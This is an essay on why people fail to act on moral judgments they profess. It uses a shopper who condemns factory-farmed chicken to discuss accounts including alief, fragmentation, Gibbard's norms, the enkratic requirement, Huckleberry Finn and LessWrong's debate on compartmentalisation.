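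If the effect is real but small, it would show that thinking about work changes what some bankers do, but MacIntyre's claim is about the standards they apply. Nobody asked the bankers whether misreporting a coin toss was wrong. Those who cheated may have had a laxer standard at work, as MacIntyre would expect, or they may have had the same standard but paid less attention to it, or just wanted the money more. In the original study, bankers reminded of their jobs agreed more strongly that financial success determines social status, which fits the last explanation, but Rahwan and colleagues didn't find this in their samples.

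Other reminders of a role have had varied effects. Scientific American's *Banking Culture Primes People to Cheat* mentions a study in which prisoners cheated more at coin-tossing after a reminder of their criminal past. Business Standard's *Why your banker plays it safe* describes an experiment in which bankers reminded of their jobs put about 20% less money into a risky investment. This might mean that banking has norms of caution as well as of greed. *Professionalism and Moral Behavior* reports that people who thought of themselves as professionals behaved less ethically, whatever the profession, which is hard to reconcile with the four non-banking rows of the table. Given the failure of the Ten Commandments experiment, it would be unwise to rely much on results from any of these brief reminders without large replications.

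### Two jobs, one person

People with two occupations offer a more direct test, since a researcher can ask the same kind of person for a moral judgment in either role. In *Different hats, different obligations*, Leavitt, Reynolds and colleagues (2012) ran one field study and two experiments with such people. They treat an occupation as a set of knowledge, including what one owes to whom, that certain situations bring to mind. Some of these obligations are absolute and others depend on a relationship. An engineer who is also a manager might think she owes safety to everyone and loyalty to her own team. The researchers found that the obligations attached to an occupation influenced people's moral judgments at work in predictable ways.

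This evidence supports the first part of MacIntyre's thesis better than the coin-tossing does, because it concerns judgments rather than conduct. But a changed judgment need not lead to changed conduct. The evidence also doesn't show that anyone was inconsistent. The engineer-manager may have different duties in her two roles, and if she could explain both sets to the people affected, she has only recognised what each role requires. A person divided in MacIntyre's sense would be unable to explain them, or would be surprised to learn that they conflicted.

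None of these experiments tests MacIntyre's claim that modern life leaves people nowhere to stand back from their roles. In a doctoral thesis, Sinnicks argues that MacIntyre overestimates how far people accept the prevailing idea of success, and so underestimates how well the communities he values can survive alongside corporations. Rozuel cites a study that describes a modest example of a place to stand back. In 1984 Edward Pajak and Joseph Blase published interviews with American schoolteachers who met in a bar after work, where they dropped the distant, authoritative manner they thought the classroom required. They talked about their problems at school as people rather than as teachers, and this seemed to help them cope. But MacIntyre's complaint was that people lack a place where reflection has some practical effect, and the teachers returned to the same role the next morning.

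## Does someone who never acts on a moral judgment really believe it?

A person who violates a principle for years may simply not believe it, in which case we don't need a divided role or a clever excuse to explain her conduct. Suppose the shopper has sincerely condemned factory-farmed chicken for ten years but has never turned down a chicken sandwich because of it. Philosophers have at least four accounts of people like her, which disagree about whether she believes what she says and, more usefully, about what would get her to stop eating factory-farmed chicken.

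### Half a belief

In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel treats a belief as a cluster of tendencies to act, think and feel in certain ways. Someone who believes that the ice on a pond is dangerously thin, in an example he borrows from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, will say so, but she will also skate warily, shudder and warn other skaters. If a person has only some of the tendencies that make up a belief, Schwitzgebel thinks we shouldn't say either that she holds it or that she doesn't.

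Schwitzgebel's main example is Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet black students never look bright to her on the first day of term, and she is more surprised when a black student says something clever than when a white student does. The shopper has a similar mixture of tendencies. She would take the chickens' side in any debate, but she feels only pleasure at a two-for-one offer on chicken thighs. Schwitzgebel sees a similar mixture in himself. He says that family matters more than work, but he leaves early for the office and comes home late, and he answers "kind of" when asked whether he really believes it.

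Some failures to act don't count against a belief. A skater might fail to warn anyone because the sun has blinded him. If factory-farmed chicken were the only protein the shopper could afford, we could infer little about her beliefs from her buying it. Schwitzgebel says such excuses must have limits, since otherwise we could reconcile any belief with any behaviour, but he doesn't work out what the limits are. This leaves the shopper's case largely unresolved, because people mostly disagree about whether price, habit or a fussy child is a good enough excuse.

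He does suggest a way to tell whether she is merely weak-willed. If she gives in only at the sandwich counter, and thinks of it as giving in, she may still hold the belief. If she also makes many small judgments that assume nothing is wrong, such as recommending a fried-chicken restaurant to a colleague, she is more like Juliet.

Rowbottom, in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, defends a rival view, that a person's confidence can change sharply with her surroundings. The shopper might be 90% sure at a dinner party that buying the chicken is wrong, and only 30% sure in the shop. Schwitzgebel objects that this leaves open what her overall attitude is, for example while she is mowing the lawn and thinking about something else. He also points out that people can have a reaction and sincerely reject it at the same time. If the shopper can say "this is wrong" as she pays, a loss of confidence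 doesn't explain the purchase. This is hard to check, though, because asking her in the shop may briefly raise her confidence, as the dinner party does.

Schwitzgebel's argument depends partly on what we want to use the word "belief" for. He worries that if sincere judgment were enough for belief, people like Juliet could too easily decide that they were free of racist attitudes. In a later essay, *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, he argues that counting conduct as part of belief directs attention to what matters and encourages people to examine themselves. But someone who counted sincere judgment alone as belief could examine herself just as hard, by asking why she doesn't act on her beliefs. So whether the shopper "really" believes what she says depends partly on how we use the word, though which tendencies she has, and why, are questions of fact.

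### Reaching for the usual sandwich

On Gendler's account in *Alief and Belief* (2007), the shopper fully believes what she says, but a more primitive mental state guides her action. In one of Gendler's examples, visitors step onto a glass walkway 4,000 feet above the floor of the Grand Canyon. They know it will hold, or they wouldn't step onto it, but some are still terrified. Gendler calls the state behind their fear an *alief*, a cluster of linked associations that a person's surroundings or thoughts can set off automatically. It typically includes an image or idea, a feeling and a readiness to move. The visitors believe that the walkway is safe but alieve something like "Not a safe place to be! Get off!"

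Gendler argues that such people aren't in doubt, deceiving themselves or forgetting what they know. She once left her wallet at home and borrowed cash from a friend. As she thanked him and explained that she didn't have her wallet, she was searching her bag for it to put the money away.

The shopper could buy a chicken sandwich in the same way, taking her usual one off the shelf while telling a friend about a documentary on broiler sheds. But this explains only her most automatic purchases. If she looks up a recipe, compares the price of chicken thighs in two shops and asks the assistant for a kilo, she is reasoning from beliefs and desires. One could test whether she buys the sandwich only out of habit by moving it to another shelf. If she asks where the chicken sandwiches have gone, habit alone doesn't explain her choice.

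The shopper's calm is also hard to explain. In most of Gendler's examples the belief and the alief are active together, which is why visitors hesitate on the glass. An alief might explain why the shopper reaches for the sandwich, but we would still need to know why her belief doesn't make her hesitate.

Some philosophers doubt that we need the concept of alief. Kwong (2012), in *Resisting Aliefs*, argues that ordinary beliefs and desires fully explain many of Gendler's cases. *Alief or belief?* proposes deciding case by case, since someone with a phobia of heights may need a different explanation from someone who just hesitates on the glass. Schwitzgebel objects to Gendler's division of the mind into beliefs that respond to evidence and habits that don't. His habits adjust, sometimes at once, when he starts parking somewhere new, while people's considered opinions can be very hard to change.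 This seems right about many moral opinions. The shopper's view of factory farming, for example, may depend more on who her friends are than on what she knows about chickens.

### An access table for lunch

The fragmentation account does explain why her belief doesn't get in the way. In 1982 the American philosopher David Lewis described how he had once thought that a street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Different parts of this inconsistent set guided him in different situations, and he hadn't put them together. Robert Stalnaker developed a similar view, on which a person's behaviour can come from several separate belief states. Andy Egan later suggested that people might even need such divisions, because their senses produce beliefs immediately but aren't always reliable. (Whether fragmentation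 is irrational is a further question.)

Elga and Rayo (2019) illustrate this idea in *Fragmentation and information access* with the example of Jack, whose neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks Jack how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately says that she lives in 23-H. If someone asks him for the name of the person in 23-H, he can't remember it. We would wrongly predict that he can answer both questions if we said he believes Beatrice lives there, and neither if we said he doesn't believe it.

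Elga and Rayo therefore describe him with an *access table*. Each row lists a situation in which he has to answer a question or make a choice, and the information immediately available to him in that situation. They use the table to predict that he will do whatever best satisfies his desires, given the information in that row. The shopper's table might look like this:

| Task | Information available for it |
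|---|---|
| Answering a survey about farming | Chickens on factory farms suffer badly. Buying their meat is wrong. |
| Judging a friend who serves factory-farmed chicken | This chicken came from a factory farm. Buying such meat is wrong. |
| Choosing lunch | The chicken sandwich is filling and costs £4. The lentil salad costs £5. |

Suppose that in every row she wants to be honest, eat well without spending much, and avoid doing wrong. On the survey, she says that buying the meat is wrong, because that is the honest answer. She disapproves of her friend for the same reason. At lunch, the sandwich is the cheaper way to eat well, and that row doesn't include the information that buying it would be wrong. She therefore buys it without discomfort, even though her survey answer was sincere and her desires haven't changed.

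The table also shows more than a contradiction in her beliefs about meat. Elga and Rayo imagine a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of police line-ups, but helps a sketch artist draw a fat man with no beard. A second witness picks beardless men but describes a bearded one to the artist. Both are confused about the beard, but only a table shows what each will do in each task. Similarly, a man who also has contradictory views about meat might tell every survey that eating it is fine, but order lentils whenever he has lunch because he can't stop thinking about the animal.

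Elga and Rayo think we should say the shopper believes that buying the meat is wrong when her table predicts enough of the behaviour that people associate with that belief. They reject the simpler rule that a person believes anything that appears in at least one row. Their view is close to Schwitzgebel's, and they cite him for it, so the two accounts are compatible. The table organises the mixed behaviour that Schwitzgebel describes.

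### What would count against the table?

An access table is easy to write once we have seen what someone does. If the shopper turned out to avoid veal, we could add a row for veal, and if she bought free-range chicken on Sundays, we could add a row for Sundays. Elga and Rayo recognise that a table with rows this narrow would just list what she does. They want rows narrow enough to account for her behaviour but broad enough to describe it systematically. A row for choosing lunch should therefore apply in canteens and on trains, even where nobody has yet watched her eat.

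The clearest evidence against her table would be a reminder that makes no difference. Suppose the shop puts a photo of a broiler shed next to the sandwiches. If she looks at the photo, says how terrible it is and cheerfully buys the sandwich, then lack of access didn't keep her calm. The students who had just discussed factory-farmed meat and refused to give it up for a single day are fairly close to this. Adding a row for "choosing lunch next to a photo" would make the table fit her behaviour without explaining it.

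A reminder could also fail because it supplies only part of what is missing. The lunch row lacks both the fact that this chicken came from a factory farm and the judgment that buying such chicken is wrong. A label on the packet might supply only the fact, and a question about what is right might supply only the judgment.

Another difficulty for the fragmentation account is that a person can have all the information she needs and still not reach the conclusion. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of a bad chess player who considers both the rules and the positions of the pieces, but chooses the worse of two moves. The rules and positions settle which move is better, so the account wrongly implies that he was missing one or the other when he chose. The shopper might likewise read the label, remember what she thinks of such farms, and never get as far as "so I shouldn't buy this".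 Elsewhere Schwarz calls fragmentation models promising but still "a crude simplification".

Psychologists have begun to study this last step in its own right. *Understanding Belief Behavior Correspondence Beliefs and Belief to Behavior Inferences* (2025) argues that earlier theories don't explain when a particular belief will influence behaviour, and gives a central role to the inferences people make from what they believe to what they do. If the shopper has never made that inference, asking her to plan next week's lunches might help more than showing her another documentary.

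### Accepting a rule and being in its grip

The American philosopher Allan Gibbard made a different distinction, between *accepting* a norm and being *in its grip*. He defined acceptance as whatever state of mind produces a "syndrome of avowal and governance" (quoted in Sinnott-Armstrong 1993, *Some Problems for Gibbard's Norm-Expressivism*). A person who accepts a norm tends to endorse it in open discussion, and that discussion then influences what she does, thinks and feels.

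Being in the grip of a norm doesn't require discussion, or even language. The philosopher Jonathan Birch notes in an abstract in *The Descent of Moral Sentiment* (2016) that Gibbard thought dogs could be in this state too. According to a reader's notes, *Reading Gibbard, Chap 4* (2010), Gibbard's examples of norms that people follow without deciding to include the distance they keep from each other in conversation. Most people who keep to it couldn't state the rule.

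Gibbard used this distinction to interpret Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. In the version published in 1963, 26 of 40 men followed an experimenter's instructions to give a stranger what they thought were electric shocks, all the way up to 450 volts. Gibbard thought they accepted a norm against hurting people but were in the grip of norms about being polite and cooperative. Künstler's *Understanding the actions of Milgram's subjects* discusses another "normative" interpretation, in which the men were following what they took to be the rules of the situation.

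The shopper may similarly accept a norm against buying the chicken while in the grip of norms about meals, such as eating what everyone else eats and not making a fuss. If so, we would expect her to choose the lentils more often when she eats alone. But the comparison with Milgram's subjects doesn't explain why she is calm. Scientific American Mind's *How Communities Shape Our Morals* describes a replication in which people hurt others only "reluctantly and with much moral conflict". The distance people keep when they talk is a better comparison, because they keep it without noticing. If the shopper doesn't notice the norms she is following, she won't notice that they conflict with the one she accepts.

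It's less clear that she accepts the norm at all if it never influences what she does. Sinnott-Armstrong imagines concluding after a discussion that he is morally required to report his betting income to the tax authorities, but having no motivation to do so because he is sure he won't be caught. If accepting a norm requires being governed by it, Gibbard seems to have to say that Sinnott-Armstrong doesn't accept this one. But if avowing a view is enough to accept it, students who defend nihilism in class just to see whether they can do it consistently would count as nihilists.

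The shopper might escape this dilemma, because governance includes thoughts and feelings. Her norm may make her angry about a documentary and disappointed in her friends. She would then accept it in Gibbard's sense, though it has never cost her a sandwich. (Whether a moral judgment must also motivate her to act is a separate dispute.)

### "You don't act on it, so you don't believe it"

A friend who has watched her eat chicken for ten years may be unimpressed by all this and conclude that she doesn't believe a word of it. How good this inference is depends on how often people who do believe it would buy the chicken anyway. Bayes' theorem shows how much difference this makes:

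P(believes | buys) = P(buys | believes) × P(believes) / P(buys)

Suppose that, after hearing her talk, we are 70% confident that she believes buying the chicken is wrong. Suppose 60% of believers and 95% of non-believers would buy it. Then of 1,000 people like her, 700 are believers, of whom 420 buy the chicken, and 300 are non-believers, of whom 285 buy it. Believers make up 420 of the 705 buyers, so seeing her buy the chicken should lower our confidence only from 70% to about 60%.

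If only 5% of believers would buy it, only 35 of the 320 buyers would be believers, and our confidence that a buyer is a believer should fall to about 11%. The friend's inference is therefore good for standards that believers rarely break, but poor for standards they break routinely. Someone who says that murder is wrong but kills people for money probably doesn't believe it in any sense that matters.

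But the shopper has bought the chicken hundreds of times. These purchases aren't independent tests, because whatever lets a believer buy chicken one week, such as habit or a missing row in her access table, will probably still be there the next. If they were independent, ten purchases would reduce our confidence from 70% to about 2%. If anyone who buys it once always buys it, believer or not, we learn no more from ten purchases than from one. We would learn more from one purchase in new circumstances, such as a week when the lentil salad is half price.

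We should also count actions that fit her judgment. Suppose she votes in a secret ballot to ban battery cages, and that 80% of believers and 40% of non-believers would do the same. Her vote doubles the odds that she is a believer, so our confidence rises from 60% to about 75%.

It is hard to find out how often people fail to act on moral judgments they really believe. Surveys can't settle this, because some people who call an act wrong may not believe it. We can't use conduct to exclude people whose belief is in doubt, because believers would then, by definition, hardly ever fail to act on their judgments.

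Schwitzgebel imagines a non-moral case in which Ben reads that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month, then drives towards it on each of the next two mornings. Ben wants to get to work and gains nothing by going the wrong way, so a lack of conviction is an unlikely explanation. If habit can override a belief that is so clearly in his interest to act on, it can presumably override a shopper's belief when acting on it would mean giving up a sandwich she likes. Ben also discovers his mistake when he reaches the bridge, but the shopper gets no such reminder when she buys her lunch.

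Schwitzgebel would resist part of this calculation, because it treats conduct only as evidence of a hidden belief. On his account, conduct is part of what belief consists in. Eating the sandwiches untroubled for ten years would then make it less true that she believes her moral judgment, however well we could explain her behaviour.

### Embryos and miscarriage

Much the same inference comes up in debates about abortion. Ord (2008) argues in *The scourge* that if embryos have the same moral status as adults from conception, natural embryo loss is one of the greatest problems of our time, and we must do almost everything in our power to prevent it. Practical Ethics, a University of Oxford blog, reports estimates that 20% to 80% of pregnancies end in miscarriage, with many people putting the figure at about half. Ord thinks people who find his conclusion unacceptable can avoid it only by giving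 up the claim about moral status.

His argument is about what follows from the claim, so it doesn't depend on what opponents of abortion do. But it's easy to turn it into an argument that they are insincere, and can't really think embryos are people because they do so little about miscarriage. Hershenov (2020) discusses a more charitable version, on which they aren't hypocrites but don't know their deepest moral commitments until a clever thought experiment reveals them. He offers a rival explanation meant to take their beliefs seriously.

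The argument about sincerity is weak as long as most people don't know how common embryo loss is. The Oxford blog calls it a "largely unknown fact", and people can't campaign against something they haven't heard of. If we start out 70% confident that someone believes the claim, and 90% of believers and 99% of non-believers do nothing about embryo loss, then learning that she does nothing should lower our confidence only to 68%. The argument is stronger when people know the figures and could do something useful. If only 20% of believers would do nothing then, and still 99% of non-believers, her inaction should lower our confidence from 70% to about 32%.

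Published replies give reasons why even well-informed people who believe embryos are persons might do little to save them. Secular Pro-Life (2013) accepts an obligation to save as many embryos as we can, but says this may not be possible and that society, with finite resources, needn't abandon its other priorities. A philosopher writing in Public Discourse, who thinks embryos are persons, says respect for them rules out deliberately killing them to benefit others. Someone could hold that view and still think the duty to prevent natural deaths is much weaker.

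These replies explain a lack of spending better than a lack of horror. If a disease killed half of all newborn babies, people would be appalled even if they could do nothing about it. Being appalled takes no money or effort, so when someone who knows the figures isn't appalled, that is better evidence against full belief than a failure to donate. It isn't conclusive, though, because most people feel very little about the deaths of distant children, and few of them would say that those children matter less. In any case, a lack of feeling would be evidence only about the people who claim that embryos have the moral status of adults, not about whether the claim is true.

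### What listeners infer

People also make the opposite inference, from what someone condemns to how she behaves. Jillian Jordan and colleagues (2017) propose in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* that people dislike hypocrites because their condemnation falsely signals that they behave well themselves. In their first two studies, condemning bad behaviour made a person seem morally good, and did so more convincingly than saying that she behaved well.

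According to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, participants in a third study thought worse of someone who illegally downloaded music when that person condemned illegal downloads than when they falsely denied making any. Participants in a fourth study were much more forgiving of "honest hypocrites", who condemn something but admit that they sometimes do it, and judged them no more harshly than people who did the same thing without condemning it.

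So when listeners find out about the shopper's lunches, her failure to act on her judgment may bother them less than the fact that they took the judgment as evidence of how she eats. She could avoid this by adding "and I'm afraid I buy it myself". But if she compartmentalises, this may not occur to her, because she doesn't think about her sandwiches while condemning factory farms, and she would then mislead people without meaning to. Participants in Jordan and colleagues' studies already knew about the conduct of the characters they judged, so the studies don't show how forgiving people would be of a hypocrite who was as surprised by her inconsistency as they were.

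## Is it irrational to keep moral judgments apart from choices?

If the shopper does believe that she ought not to buy factory-farmed chicken, buying it may be irrational as well as wrong. Philosophers who think so rely on the enkratic requirement. In *Reasons and rationality*, the British philosopher John Broome states it roughly this way: rationality requires you to intend to do what you believe your reasons require of you.

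Broome's full version, which Frápolli and Villanueva quote, adds two conditions. The rule applies to the shopper only if she believes that she won't avoid the meat unless she intends to, and that intending to avoid it would make her do so. Under the first condition, if the shop is shut and she can't buy chicken tonight, she needn't intend to avoid it. The second creates an odd loophole, because a shopper who is convinced she'll give in whatever she intends doesn't break the rule.

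### Two ways to read the rule

Let B mean that the shopper believes she ought to stop buying the meat, I that she intends to stop, and R that rationality requires whatever follows in brackets. The rule then has two readings, which Way, in *The Symmetry of Rational Requirements*, sets side by side:

Narrow: B → R(I)

Wide: R(B → I)

On the narrow reading, if she judges that she ought to stop, rationality requires her to intend to stop. On the wide reading, which Broome defends, rationality requires only that she not have the judgment without the intention, so she can comply by intending to stop or by giving up the judgment. According to Fink's *The Property of Rationality*, Broome holds that the choice of reading makes no difference to who counts as fully rational. A person who has the judgment but lacks the intention is at fault on both readings, which differ over what she has to do about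 it.

The main argument for the wide reading is that people sometimes reach their judgments irrationally. If a man concludes from a horoscope that he ought to sell his house, the narrow reading implies that rationality requires him to intend to sell it. It would be more sensible for him to stop believing the horoscope, which the wide reading allows.

Feeling no conflict doesn't excuse the shopper on either reading. Broome says that rationality imposes "strict liability", meaning that someone with contradictory beliefs is not fully rational even if she sees nothing wrong with having them. But the enkratic requirement concerns what the shopper believes she ought to do, all things considered. If she believes that buying the chicken is wrong, but not that she ought, all things considered, not to buy it, she doesn't break the requirement by buying it.

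She may instead break another requirement Way discusses, to believe what follows from one's other beliefs. If she believes that buying the chicken is wrong, and that she ought never to do anything wrong, but hasn't concluded that she ought not to buy it, the gap is between two beliefs. This may describe compartmentalisation better than a missing intention does. It also suggests a different remedy, since she needs to finish her reasoning before willpower can help her.

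Some philosophers doubt that rationality always requires people to intend what they believe they ought to do. Reisner argues that this rule, in its classic form, may not be a requirement of rationality at all. *Akrasia and Uncertainty* (Wedgwood, 2013) argues that breaking it need not be irrational when a person is uncertain what they ought to do. A mother might be 80% sure that she ought to give her savings to famine relief, and 20% sure that doing so would gravely wrong her children. She could reasonably give away half, even though she thinks this is probably not what she ought to do.

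Even a clear breach of the rule may not matter much in itself. Broome points out that fashion also has requirements, such as not wearing bell-bottom trousers, but that this doesn't mean anyone ought to obey them. He thinks it is a real question whether we have reason to do what rationality requires. He also keeps rationality apart from morality, so any wrong the shopper does to the chickens is a separate fault from her inconsistency.

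### Becoming consistent by lowering one's standards

The wide reading seems to let the shopper comply by deciding that buying the chicken is fine because she is going to buy it anyway. The philosopher Mark Schroeder, whom Way quotes, calls this rationalisation, and objects that on the wide reading it is just as good a way of complying as following one's conscience.

Way replies that being rational requires people to change their minds on suitable grounds, as well as to comply with the requirement. The shopper's judgment that she ought not to buy something is a suitable ground for intending not to buy it, but her intention to buy it is no evidence that buying it is all right. In *Basing permissions*, Broome also explains the difference by saying that rationality prohibits basing some attitudes on others. Niko Kolodny, a critic of the wide reading, gives the example of a bolt of lightning that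 jolts someone out of one of two inconsistent beliefs. A knock on the head could likewise make the shopper consistent without improving her reasoning.

Way adds that a person can know she ought to do something and still not intend to do it. She may then be unable to drop the belief rationally, which leaves forming the intention as her only option. So giving up the judgment is mainly useful to people who had poor grounds for it.

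If the shopper's judgment is correct, lowering her standards to match what she buys is a change for the worse. The chickens are better off if she stays inconsistent, because while she still holds the judgment she might vote against battery cages, or cut back on meat after a reminder, as some of the California students may have done. Once she has talked herself out of it, she has no judgment to be reminded of.

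If her judgment is mistaken, though, changing it to fit her conduct could bring her closer to the truth. Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, notes that people who commit atrocities often come to believe they are doing right. But he thinks the same tendency can be the start of moral insight when sympathy has changed what someone does.

### Huck and the slave hunters

Huckleberry Finn is the standard example of a person who does better by ignoring his moral judgment. In Mark Twain's 1884 novel, Huck is a white boy of 13 or 14 travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has grown up in Missouri believing that helping a slave escape wrongs the owner. When Jim talks about freeing his wife and children too, Huck's conscience torments him, and he paddles off to turn Jim in. Two armed slave hunters stop him and ask whether the man on his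 raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell them the truth, can't do it, and says "He's white". Afterwards he feels that he has done wrong.

In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, Bennett (1974) sees Huck's case as a contest between sympathy and a bad morality, in which sympathy fortunately wins. He thinks people should use their sympathies to check their principles, though not always follow them. He contrasts Huck with the Nazi leader Heinrich Himmler, who on Bennett's account kept his human sympathies but overrode them for the sake of his principles, and suffered stomach pains as a result.

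Holton disputes this account of Himmler. In the speech that Bennett quotes, Himmler also said that decency was owed to people of "our own blood and to no one else", and he was already discussing his stomach pains with his fiancée in 1928, years before the killings. If Himmler felt no sympathy for his victims, he had none to override. On either account, consistently acting on one's moral judgments is no virtue when those judgments are monstrous.

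The American philosopher Nomy Arpaly gives Huck more credit than Bennett does. She thinks Huck can't betray Jim because, on the raft, he has come to see Jim as a person, though he has never put this into words. If so, he does the right thing for the right reason while believing it is wrong. She and Timothy Schroeder call doing right against one's own judgment *inverse akrasia*.

Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, points out that Huck's sympathies are as biased as his principles. When Jim plans to free his children, Huck feels sorry for their owner. In the last part of the novel, Huck and Tom Sawyer could easily free Jim from a locked cabin, but they play at a romantic escape for three weeks while rats bite him. Huck shows no concern when Jim bites on a piece of brass candlestick that they have hidden in his food. Clarke concludes that people need conscious deliberation to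 overcome bad moral assumptions, and that Huck gave it up after meeting the slave hunters, when he decided to do whatever "come handiest at the time".

Holton doubts that Huck went against his judgment. When Twain read the scene to audiences in 1895, he added a line in which Huck says, "I couldn't seem to tell whether I was doing right or doing wrong". On this reading, Huck is undecided when he lies to the slave hunters, so he has no settled judgment to violate. Arpaly has said that her argument doesn't depend on reading Twain correctly. That is a fair reply if the question is whether such a case is possible, but Holton also examines her other examples and finds that none of them fits her description of Huck. He therefore thinks that people rarely act for a good moral reason without any idea that they are doing so.

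Whichever reading is right, Huck isn't compartmentalising, because the conflict between his judgment and his conduct makes him miserable. If he were compartmentalising, he would agree with the preacher about runaway slaves on Sunday and hide Jim on Monday without noticing any conflict. Jim would be just as safe, but nothing would prompt Huck to wonder whether the preacher was wrong. So the example shows at most that it can be good to act against a moral judgment, not that it is good to keep the judgment out of mind.

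### Quitting for reasons one hasn't noticed

Arpaly also argues that acting against one's judgment can be more rational than following it. *acting rationally* (2019), a blog post about an article she published in 2000, retells her case of Emily, who believes that she should finish her doctorate in chemistry. The work doesn't suit her, and she grows increasingly dissatisfied. Eventually she quits, without ever having reasoned her way to the view that she should.

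Emily's judgment that she should stay is only one of her beliefs, and she may have reached it by overlooking much of what she knows about herself. Her dissatisfaction may be a response to what she overlooked. If so, and if being rational means responding well to all one's reasons, she is more rational in quitting than she would have been in staying. Arpaly, quoted in the blog post *Rational Akrasia* (2009), says that following one's judgment can be significantly irrational in cases where going against it would be only trivially irrational.

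Broome thinks no ordinary speaker would describe people as rational for acting against a firm belief about what they ought to do. However, he adds that he means people with no other attitudes in favour of the act, and that Arpaly's Huck is not like that. Broome and Arpaly can agree that Emily is not fully rational if she quits while believing that she should stay, since Arpaly considers this a fault, though a trivial one. On the wide reading, Emily can also correct the fault by giving up the belief. This is the sensible option for her, because her dissatisfaction is evidence about whether she should stay. The same option looked like a loophole for the shopper, whose intention to buy chicken is no evidence about whether she may buy it.

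The shopper's appetite, unlike Emily's restlessness, does not seem to be responding to a reason she has overlooked. She already knew that chicken was cheap and tasty when she decided that buying it was wrong. She also buys the same sandwich whether or not the bird suffered, whereas Emily's restlessness would go away if the work suited her better.

Jeff Sebo offers the shopper a better defence in *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia* (2014). He argues that a person can make two best judgments at once, one more comprehensive than the other, and can rationally act on the less comprehensive one. The shopper might judge that the sandwich is the best lunch on the shelf, and also that, considering the farms, she ought to leave it there. Buying it is rational relative to the first judgment. This explains how she can choose sensibly between sandwiches, but not why she should act on the judgment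 that leaves more out.

### A safeguard against one's own conclusions

People on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning better, have argued for years over whether compartmentalisation is a fault or a protection. The forum's definition, keeping information and processes in the mind separate, is broader than the one moral psychologists use. Its example is a religious scientist who doesn't apply scientific thinking outside the lab.

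Anna Salamon argues against compartmentalisation in *Compartmentalization in epistemic and instrumental rationality* (2010). She claims that many techniques for forming accurate beliefs work by reducing it, and that extending them to more of the mind also helps people achieve their goals. She asks readers to imagine designing a mind with an indicator that signals when the mind has reached its goal. Such a mind will also learn tricks that set off the indicator without reaching the goal. If the shopper's indicator is feeling like a kind person, condemning factory farms over dinner will set it off with less effort than eating lentils.

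Phil Goetz argues for caution in *Reason as memetic immune disorder* (2009). The writer A. J. Jacobs tried to follow every commandment in the Bible for a year and found that many, such as stoning adulterers, were impossible, embarrassing or illegal. Goetz observes that this hardly troubles the many Americans who call the Bible the word of God, and that adult converts are often more zealous than people who grew up in the faith. He suggests that people who have long lived with a dangerous idea also acquire blind spots that stop them from acting on it. A newcomer gets the idea without the blind spots, and a consistent reasoner may remove them. *Buckets and memetic immune disorders*, a later post, describes Goetz's worry as the danger of merging mental "buckets" that began as separate. It contrasts this with a later essay by Salamon about single buckets that should be several. Someone has this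 second problem if she can't admit that buying the chicken was wrong without concluding that she is a terrible person.

In 2013 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defended a related habit, that of not accepting a conclusion even when given a valid argument for it. In *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, he recalls a friend complaining that people lack the skill of believing arguments. Alexander nodded along, but hours later thought, "Wait, no, that would be a terrible idea." He could out-argue most uneducated people whether or not he was right, and writers of eccentric history books could do the same to him. If 4 of 100 surprising theories are true, and a reader finds all the true ones and half of the false ones convincing, only about 8% of the theories that convince him are true, so he would do better to ignore the whole genre.

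Alexander opens his original post by noting that he is probably approaching "the bog-standard idea of compartmentalization from a different angle". But the reader who shrugs off the history book doesn't believe its conclusion, so he can ignore it without breaking the enkratic requirement, whereas the shopper believes her own conclusion. Alexander's habit is therefore a stronger reason to be slow to make moral judgments than to make them and not act on them.

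A commenter on LessWrong gave an example about belief. Someone shows you a convincing argument that paraquat, a highly poisonous weedkiller, is a health tonic. You believe it, you want to be healthy, and you can think of no logical reason not to drink it, but you still don't. On this view, people can't spot every flaw in an argument, so it is a good thing that they don't always act on their conclusions.

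Another commenter replied that this is a higher standard of proof for acts that seem likely to kill you. That seems right, and it makes the example weaker support for compartmentalisation. Someone who holds the glass and thinks "I'm not sure enough to risk this" has considered the belief when choosing and judged it too weak to act on. A third person doubted that evolution had selected for compartmentalisation itself, since it could be a side effect of a brain built from many separate mechanisms, in which case its existence is no evidence that it is useful.

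### Bad arguments or expensive ones?

Keeping moral judgments apart from choices is a useful safeguard only if it stops a larger share of bad arguments than of good ones. Suppose a woman meets 100 moral arguments, of which 30 are sound, and half of the sound ones and half of the unsound ones ask her to give something up. If she never acts on those, 15 sound arguments and 35 unsound ones remain. The share of sound arguments is still 30%, so she has spared herself some sacrifices without getting any better at avoiding mistakes.

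Goetz's own example of equality shows how badly this can turn out. He says Americans long professed that all people are equal, but had blind spots so large that the belief didn't even move them to free the slaves. Those blind spots let people who profited from slavery ignore a good argument, rather than filtering out a bad one. Huck's reluctance, by contrast, led him to do something that could have made his neighbours despise him, so it can't have been merely a dislike of personal sacrifice.

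Costs still matter to someone who is reasoning well, because they affect how sure she should be before acting. Let *p* be her confidence in the argument, *G* the net good she does by acting on it if it is right, and *L* what she loses by acting on it if it is wrong. Acting is worthwhile when *pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, which means when

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

With the weedkiller, *G* is slightly better health and *L* is her life. If her life matters a million times more to her, she should be at least 99.9999% sure before she drinks. With the chicken, *L* is about a pound and a duller lunch. If sparing the bird would matter four times as much as that, she should give up the sandwich once she is more than 20% sure. A shopper who is 70% sure therefore can't justify buying the sandwich by saying she isn't sure enough, though that would be a good reason not to drink the weedkiller.

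A weakness of the formula is that a clever arguer can always claim that more is at stake. If he says that *G* is a billion, almost any confidence in his argument is enough to justify acting on it. Alexander's habit is useful here because it lets people distrust that number, but it is much less useful against a modest claim about chickens that the shopper has already accepted.

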